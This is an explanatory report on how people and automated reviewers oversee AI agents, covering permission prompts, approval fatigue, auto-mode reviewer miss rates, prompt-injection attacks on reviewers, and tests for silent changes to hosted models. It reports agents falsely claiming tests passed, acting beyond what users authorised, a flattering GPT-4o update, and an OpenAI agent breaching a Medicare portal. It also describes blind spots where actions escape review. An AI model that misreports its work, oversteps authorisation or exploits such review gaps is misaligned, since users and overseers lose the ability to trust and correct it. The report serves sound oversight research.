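A better display can reduce how much users have to read. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a tool that gives users interactive evidence for a web agent's answer. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested a visual display of coding agents' traces with 20 people, who answered multiple-choice questions about ten real sessions. The results suggest that the display helped them understand the sessions and locate errors more effectively and quickly than an ordinary text log did. But people who are asked to locate an error know that there is one, while users in everyday work first have to suspect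 it.

Alarms could help with that. *CURA* (2026) proposes run-time alarms for agents that operate a computer, using a monitor that does not change the agent. An alarm that judged every step separately would face the base-rate problem described earlier. Suppose one session in ten contains a single bad step, and each session has 59 steps. If the alarm catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of the others, the user will get about 30 alarms in ten sessions, of which fewer than one, on average, will be correct.

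A monitor that looks for contradictions between steps might do better. Wang and colleagues estimate that an independent judge could have caught 74% of the failures by reading the evidence the agents ignored. They based this on the records and did not rerun the agents with such a judge.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a simpler indicator, in which the interface marks any claim of success for which the log contains no action that verified it. For example, it would mark a report that all tests had passed if the agent had never run them. Users could then spot some unsupported claims without reading the whole log. The indicator would not have exposed the silent defects in the programming experiment, because the checks there really had passed.

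## Permission prompts and automated reviewers

A permission prompt gives the user a chance to stop an error before the agent makes it, whereas reading a trace can reveal the error only afterwards. The agent shows the user an action it is about to take, such as deleting a file or running a command, and waits for approval. No monitor has to detect a departure first, so a prompt can in principle stop errors that nobody anticipated. However, many agents ask in the same way whether or not anything is wrong.

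### Why a prompt carries little information

Suppose an agent asks for permission before every command, and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. When a prompt appears, the chance that the command is dangerous is still one in 1,000, so the appearance of a prompt doesn't help the user identify dangerous commands. It would be a stronger sign of danger if the agent ran most harmless commands without asking.

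When every command triggers a prompt, the user has to work out from the command's text whether it is dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, reports that most prompts in commercial agents show one raw command line, which gives users little to judge by. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper links 105 of 290 reported incidents involving files to problems with users' review of the agent's actions. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not shown what the command would do (some involved both).

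### How often people say no

The AI company Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. As with dismissed alarms, the rate alone does not show this, since nearly all the commands may have been harmless. People may also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the contrast suggests that users push back when asked about something they have an opinion on.

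Many users have stopped answering prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (text instructions to the computer). Almost half of users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, and some of these rules let the agent run almost anything.

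Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and intervene when something goes wrong.

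The figures fit that interpretation, but also less reassuring ones. A user who gets no permission prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so some interruptions may replace rejected permission prompts. The most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so a higher interruption rate does not show that users catch more dangerous actions. People who have run 750 sessions are also unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

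*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission prompts, 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after many similar requests. Another often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline. An agent that learns from past approvals could therefore infer that a user wants to allow an action when they approved it only because they were tired.

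Rejections can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while debugging with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. After a while the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it respected the refusals. A user who denies a request may mean "not this command" or "do not do this by any means", and an allow-or-deny prompt does not distinguish the two.

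Users who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not (70% against 43%). The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on self-reports, but the results suggest that warning users about the risks will not be enough.

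### The August 2026 experiment

Approval rates and surveys do not measure how many dangerous actions a prompt stops. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the experiment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

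Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in the user's place. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports these totals and the number of commands that only one side caught. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
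|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Human review therefore added 0.6 percentage points to what the reviewer achieved alone.

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. At their overall detection rate, they would have caught about 16. The commands that the reviewer missed seem to have been harder for people too, which made people a poor backup for it. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two difficult ones could account for much of this overlap.

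The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rejection rate did not change. This looks like approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within a session also explains only part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Some may have been used to approving prompts in their everyday work, and others may not have recognised the danger.

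### How an automated reviewer works

Anthropic calls the setting that uses its reviewer "auto mode". According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because users can inspect those edits with version control, software that keeps earlier versions of files. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder go to the reviewer.

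The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it approves the action, the action runs. If it doesn't, the second stage reviews the same information, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

Anthropic published error rates for this design in March 2026. On 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some actions that the first would have stopped. Of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than the user had authorised, the first stage alone missed 6.6% and both stages together missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

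The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent could not persuade the reviewer that a bad action was safe. Leaving out the results protects the reviewer from prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. But without the results, if an agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

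When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system hands the decision back to the user. If no user is available, the program ends. This rule deals with agents that keep attempting forbidden actions and reviewers that block too much. It cannot help when the reviewer approves a dangerous action, because nothing is blocked and the user gets no prompt.

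OpenAI has a similar design. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a separate agent that replaces the user's approval when Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it checks. Claude Code's human users approve 97%. The two products send different actions for review, but the comparison shows why a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. A better measure is how many dangerous actions get through. In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, according to a second-hand summary, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026).

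### The case for replacing the prompt

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version extended this to every plan. In October the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

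1. People approve almost every prompt, often without reading it.
2. Many people turn the prompts off, so for them the alternative to an automated reviewer is no check at all.
3. The reviewer catches far more dangerous actions than people do, and it does not tire.
4. Replacing the prompt therefore makes agents safer, and it also lets them work for longer.

The second point is enough to justify the change for users who already skip every prompt, since even a mediocre reviewer is an improvement for them. It does not apply to users who read each command. Anthropic wrote in March that the change is "arguably a regression" for such users.

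The third point rests mainly on the August experiment, which the developer of the reviewer designed and published. The testers also had no work of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than a user whose files were at risk. But they knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Every session also contained a dangerous command, which is probably far more than most users encounter, and people tend to miss a larger share of problems when problems are rarer. The testers' 13.6% catch rate could therefore be too low or too high for everyday use, but the reviewer caught more than six times as many commands. Higher stakes alone seem unlikely to close that gap for commands as clearly dangerous as these.

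A larger problem is that the published experiment does not report how often the reviewer blocked safe commands. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The false-block rate of 0.4% is reassuring, but it comes from different actions and an earlier version of the reviewer.

The reviewer's two published miss rates also measure different kinds of error. In the experiment, it missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands. The 17% is its miss rate on real cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. By definition, people had caught some of those cases, so the 17% should not be compared with the testers' 86% as if the tasks were the same.

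In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Independent evidence points to the same weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks where it was unclear what the user had authorised. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 (37%) never reached the reviewer, because the agent made the changes by editing files in the project folder.

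Ji and colleagues tested the version available in April, and Anthropic has strengthened the reviewer since. Even if the reviewer had not changed, the 81% miss rate and the 89% catch rate from August could both be accurate, because a reviewer can flag deleting a production database as dangerous, but only the user knows which of two old databases she wanted to delete. Prompts are probably most useful for questions about what the user wants, which may be why people reject so many plans.

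Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so auto mode's could be lower simply because the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in that mode. Users also choose their own mode and may base that choice on the task.

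### An experiment with non-developers

People scored much better in the closest independent comparison. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of emails and travel. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

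One group had to approve every action, and its members blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Their task was easier than spotting one bad shell command among dozens. There were only 18 prompts, more than a third of them concerned something the user had not asked for, and each described the action in plain language, including the amount or recipient. Approving an unrequested action was not always a mistake. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and some may have been glad it did.

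For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the user. Seven of those ten were unrequested, compared with seven of the 18 sent to the first group. Yet the second group blocked slightly less, 53.9%. Removing harmless prompts does not seem to have made people more selective, although the session was probably too short for much fatigue to develop.

A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140, so most decisions still went to prompts. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, and they had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Yan describes this as a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule.

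The tests differ too much for their results to give a single detection rate for people or for reviewers.

| Test | What there was to catch | Caught by people | Caught by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands | 14% | 89% |
| Anthropic, March | Real actions beyond what the user authorised | Some, by definition | 83% |
| Ji and colleagues | Dangerous actions with unclear authorisation | – | 19% |
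| Yan | Unrequested extras in everyday tasks | 60% | All seven, sent to the user |

### Attacks on the reviewer

Outside companies have tested the reviewer against deliberate attacks at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a prompt injection test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. This result is better evidence of the models' own resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness, because the same models without the reviewer gave way to only 0.09% of attempts on average, or about one in 1,100.

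The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) imagines a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files before running the tests. The download tool secretly sends out the user's data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, because the command looks like ordinary setup.

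*Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes a reviewer that could catch some attacks of this kind. Its system, Caper, runs the command on a copy of the agent's environment. The reviewer then receives a report of what the command did, which is better evidence than the command's text. The system either keeps the changes or undoes them and tells the agent why. This works well for changes to files, but the system cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

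### Noticing when the reviewer is wrong

Someone still has to discover the dangerous actions that an automated reviewer approves. Users are less likely to be watching, because the reviewer is meant to free them to do something else. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Few users check afterwards by other means. Only 20% of developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

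Reading a sample of the approved actions would not help much in finding the dangerous ones that the reviewer missed. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer misses 17% of those. About one approved action in 5,900 would then be dangerous, and someone who read 500 at random would have roughly an 8% chance of seeing at least one. The reviewer's record of blocks would not help either, since it contains only the actions that the reviewer caught. One customer, Gusto, found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions and took this as evidence that the reviewer was working, but blocks show only that the reviewer is active, not what it misses.

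Limiting what an agent can reach gives some protection even when neither the reviewer nor the user notices a problem. Willison prefers this approach and wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm. It also reduces the number of approval decisions. When a reviewer receives too many routine requests, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox first rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

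Prompts could then be kept for the few actions that matter most. Anthropic analysed other companies' agents and classified only 0.8% of their actions as irreversible, so prompts limited to those would be rare. Vorwerck describes engineers who already do something similar. One uses auto mode for most tasks but checks every action himself when the agent is working on live infrastructure, and another has stopped auto mode from approving messages to other people. Anthropic also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It remains uncertain whether users would read these rarer prompts more carefully, since the participants in Yan's study did not become more selective when they had fewer prompts to answer.

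## How users discover that a hosted model has changed

People who use an AI system regularly learn which tasks it handles well and which answers to check. This knowledge can go out of date overnight if the system runs on another company's computers, as many language models do, because the company can change the system without changing its name or appearance. This is a change in the system itself rather than drift in its inputs.

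### What can change

A company may replace a model with a newly trained version and keep the old name. It may also change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

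A company may save money by running a compressed copy of the model that stores its internal numbers less precisely, which is called quantisation. A server fault can also change the answers. These changes need not produce an error message, and a user who asks a question only once gets a fluent answer but has no earlier one to compare it with.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon reported that the model flattered them excessively and, according to VentureBeat (2025), supported delusions and destructive ideas.

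According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's standard tests generally looked good before it released the update, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and based its decision on the favourable results.

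The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes this probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to revealing the problem.

OpenAI clearly saw the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

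A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator looked for the cause of the flattery in the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that Pliny claimed to have extracted the prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. But a difference between the two would not establish the cause, because OpenAI had changed the prompt during those days and attributed the flattery to training.

### Faults that affected only some users

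Three overlapping faults in Anthropic's Claude models in August and September 2025 took much longer to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | Fix released 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | 2 September |
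| A compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The most probable next token sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

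Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not tell their reports apart from the usual complaints and did not investigate until late August. Its own tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The flattery was easier to spot than the server faults because users could see it in ordinary conversations. The faults were intermittent and produced different symptoms, so users' reports contradicted one another.

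A similar case followed in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced about a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. According to Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?*, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March to make the tool faster, and reversed this in April. In late March, a bug began erasing the model's record of its earlier reasoning on every turn in some sessions, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. On 16 April, Anthropic told the model to keep its final responses under 100 words, an instruction it linked in tests to a 3% drop in performance. It had resolved all three problems by 20 April, about six weeks after the first change.

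### One user's impression and many users' reports

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one day and a poor one the next. Suppose that 10% of a model's answers are normally bad, and that a fault raises this to 15%. Someone who asks 20 questions a day will get four or more bad answers on 13% of days without the fault and on 35% of days with it. If the fault is present on one day in 50, a user who gets four or more bad answers in a day should raise their estimate of the chance of a fault that day only from 2% to about 5%.

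A thousand such users receive 20,000 answers a day. About 2,000 of those would be bad on an ordinary day, and chance would rarely move that total by more than 85. With the fault, about 3,000 would be bad, an increase that chance could not plausibly explain.

Complaints are weaker evidence than a count of all bad answers, because people choose whether to complain. In a service with a million such users, about 130,000 would have a day that bad even if nothing had changed. The number of complaints therefore means little without the usual number for comparison, and press coverage can raise it without any new fault. Anthropic began its 2025 investigation when reports became more frequent and more persistent.

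Small faults are hard to detect even with good records. If every answer affected by the first Claude fault had been bad, the fault, at 0.8% of requests, would have raised a 10% rate of bad answers to only 10.7%. Anthropic would have needed to grade about 28,000 answers from before the fault began and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level.

Pooling also cannot correct a measurement that favours the wrong thing, as OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o showed. The same problem arose in a dispute during the 2026 case. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chipmaker AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that recent changes were mainly product choices, including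 one that made Claude's reasoning less visible. If her measure depended on visible reasoning, that change alone could have lowered it. Others cited falling benchmark scores, but the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the tests had used different sets of tasks, and he found little change on the tasks they shared.

Anthropic's later account partly supports the complaints. There were real faults, and they came from product changes, as Cherny had said. But the earliest dates from March, so they do not explain a decline that began in January.

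### Comparing distributions of answers

Users can get better evidence by sending fixed prompts many times and comparing the answers with a reference collection. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this into a two-sample test, like the one the hospital used to compare new scans with old ones. The tests covered Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so a tester can run a trusted copy.

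The test measures how similar answers to the same prompt are. For two answers y and y′, let k(y, y′) be the share of positions at which both have the same token or character. If P is the trusted copy and Q is the hosted model, the distance between them, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

MMD = average k within P + average k within Q − 2 × average k between P and Q

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 20% of positions on average, and two from the hosted model do too. If an answer from one and an answer from the other match at only 18.5% on average, the distance is 0.20 + 0.20 − 2 × 0.185 = 0.03. If the two models are the same, the distance should be close to zero.

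The tester can check whether chance could produce such a distance by pooling all the answers, splitting them at random into two groups and measuring again. After repeating this many times, the tester concludes that the models differ if fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original.

Gao and colleagues used 250 answers from each model, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. In simulations, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting a model altered by compression or watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much less likely to detect the mildest compression. It always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75% of the time.

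They then tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model offered by a particular company, in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% significance level and accepted versions of a model in either full precision or the common 16-bit format as faithful copies.

| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
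| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

At the 1% significance level, we would expect fewer than one false alarm by chance among 31 endpoints, so most of the 11 differences are probably real. Liang co-founded Together, which passed every test, but the team did not tell any provider about the work before publishing it.

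A hosted model can differ from the original without being worse. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was at a distance of about 0.03 from the original, roughly as far as the original is from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But on a coding test, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences, so a user who cares about quality would still have to grade some answers.

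A full set of tests on one endpoint cost less than $2, but users of closed models such as GPT or Claude have no trusted copy to run. They can only compare the model's current answers with answers they saved before the change.

### Cheaper and more frequent tests

Running the test every hour would cost about $146 a year at the prices of one OpenAI model, compared with 14 cents for their own method, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues. Their method sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, but a lasting shift in their averages suggests that the model has changed.

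Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers, many for months, and found 37 suspected changes. Almost all were in models with published weights, which users might expect to be stable. Nobody has confirmed most of the changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two said they could not share details.

Only 23% of the endpoints they reached on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without using the probabilities. They look for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, then set the model to always choose the most likely token. Tiny variations in computation make the unaltered model alternate between the two, but even a small change to the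 model can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

They send five such prompts three times each. If the two tokens are still tied, one prompt will give the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, but all five will do so only about once in 1,000 tests. Over 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. One of these changes matched an entry in the provider's public changelog.

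An hourly test at the 5% level would give about 438 false alarms a year. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates evidence over time using e-values, scores that average at most 1 while nothing has changed. The running product of these scores has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 without a real change, however often the user checks.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test from Gao and colleagues to three companies that resell access to well-known models. It found that one company's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from those of the official model. The paper also warns that passing the test does not prove a provider is serving the model it claims to, since the test covers only the prompts it used. A provider could recognise those prompts and send only them to the original model.

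These tests also examine the model through its API, the interface that programmers use. The 2026 changes to Claude Code did not affect the API, so these tests would not have detected them. Users of an application would have to run fixed tasks in the application itself.

### Version labels and notices

Many providers let developers choose a fixed version of a model by name. This helps when the provider releases a new version under a new name, but the name does not describe the system prompt, the compression or the condition of the servers. A provider can also redirect the name to a different model. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. It recorded this in its public list of changes, but a program that kept requesting the old name would not necessarily have alerted anyone.

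Only two of the nine providers that Gao and colleagues tested disclosed techniques that could alter a model's answers. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to list their known limitations. That list can include only problems OpenAI knows about, and OpenAI did not know about the flattery when it released the GPT-4o update.

A status page, where a company reports current faults, has the same limit. On 9 September 2025 Anthropic wrote that it had found and resolved two problems with Claude's answers, according to a copy kept by IsDown (2025). Three days later Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the second problem had affected Opus 3 too. An Opus 3 user who read the first notice could reasonably have concluded that they were imagining any remaining trouble.

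### Late notice in the Australian Medicare case

An incident notice matters most to people who have no other way of learning what happened. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending. The Australian government was not the agent's user, so it could not read a trace or refuse a permission prompt.

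Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
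| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach only by looking back through billions of agent runs, which may explain much of the first delay but does not explain the 29 days or more between recording the incident and sending the email. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where it lay unread for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

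OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But the flaw allowed entry without an account or password, so anyone else who discovered it could have used it too during the 29 days when the agency did not know about it.

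## Testing whether a monitoring design works, and what the law requires

OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach reached the right agency, but nobody there read it at first. A test that checked only whether the email arrived would have passed. Signals from monitors of AI systems can also go unread, so a useful test has to include the people who receive them.

### Testing the monitor and the user together

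A developer who multiplies the share of departures a monitor catches by the share of alarms users act on will get a wrong estimate of how many departures users respond to if the two shares were measured on different cases. For example, users may act on nearly every alarm in a laboratory where nearly all alarms are true, but ignore the same alarm at work after weeks of false ones.

In a combined test, people do realistic work with the complete system, including the monitor's usual false alarms and misses. The experimenters plant errors, called seeded faults, to see whether people detect them. A second group does the same work without the indicator, to show how much it contributes.

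The table compares two hypothetical designs for supervising an agent. Design A highlights the actions that its monitor rates as doubtful and gives a reason for each. Design B shows a red warning before every action. The users of each design review 1,000 actions, 50 of which contain a seeded fault.

| Measure | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded faults detected | 35 of 50 (70%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
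| Average time to detection | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Needless interventions | 19 of 950 (2%) | 855 of 950 (90%) |
| Correct action after detection | 28 of 35 (80%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Added work per 100 actions | 10 minutes | 60 minutes |

Design B scores better on the first two measures only because its users stop almost everything. Someone who stopped 90% of actions at random would also catch about 45 of the 50 faults. Because Design B's users stop actions without working out what is wrong, they often do the wrong thing next. They deal correctly with 18 of the 50 faults (36%), compared with 28 (56%) for Design A.

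Time to detection can mislead in another way, because the average covers only the faults that people detected. Suppose ten people each encounter a fault. With one display, six notice it after 5 seconds and two after a minute, for an average of about 19 seconds. With another display, the same six notice it after 5 seconds and nobody else does. The second display seems almost four times as fast, although it helped fewer people. The share of all faults caught before they do harm is a safer measure.

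The work a monitoring design adds matters because users may switch off a design that takes too much of their time. Researchers can measure this work by timing it, by testing how much worse people do at another task, or by asking people how hard they worked.

The base-rate problem applies here too. In the test, Design A causes about one needless stop for every two faults it catches. If only one action in 1,000 is faulty in everyday use, it will cause nearly 30 needless stops for every fault it catches. The 70% detection rate might not hold under those conditions.

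### What makes the results misleading

People who know that a study is about errors look for errors. Experimenters can reduce this problem by giving participants another reason for the study, as Anthropic did in its August experiment, and explaining the real one afterwards. They must also ensure that a planted fault can do no harm if nobody catches it.

Faults are usually too frequent as well. A two-hour session with one fault per 1,000 actions might contain none, so experimenters plant many more than users would meet at work. People can miss a much larger share when faults are rare. The radiologists missed 12% of cancers when half the cases had cancer, but 30% in an ordinary screening clinic, where cancer is rare.

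Short test sessions leave little time for complacency to develop, so users look more careful than they would after three months with a reliable system. But short sessions can also underestimate users, who have little time to learn which mistakes the system tends to make. The lack of real stakes may make participants careless, but knowing that they are being watched may make them more careful.

The choice of faults may matter most. Participants in the programming study described earlier fixed most of the silent defects in the easiest task but hardly any in the hardest. A developer who picked the faults could therefore make almost any design look good. The result would be more credible if somebody else chose the faults from past incidents.

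Testing people during their ordinary work avoids several of these problems. Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, and tell the screener about the test straight after the decision. A company with 200 people overseeing an AI system could show each of them one seeded fault a month. If they caught 70% of the faults, each month's figure would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The faults would be rare, the work would be real and the staff would have had time to grow complacent. The company would need a reliable way to remove each fault before anybody acted on it.

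### How many people a surprise test needs

A fault can surprise a participant properly only once. After the first one, the participant expects more, so the cleanest test gives each person a single fault and records whether they caught it. This makes tests large. Let p₁ and p₂ be the true detection rates with two designs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each design needs roughly this many participants:

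n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Detection rate with the old design | With the new design | Participants per design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 29 | 58 |
| 60% | 80% | 79 | 158 |
| 60% | 70% | 353 | 706 |

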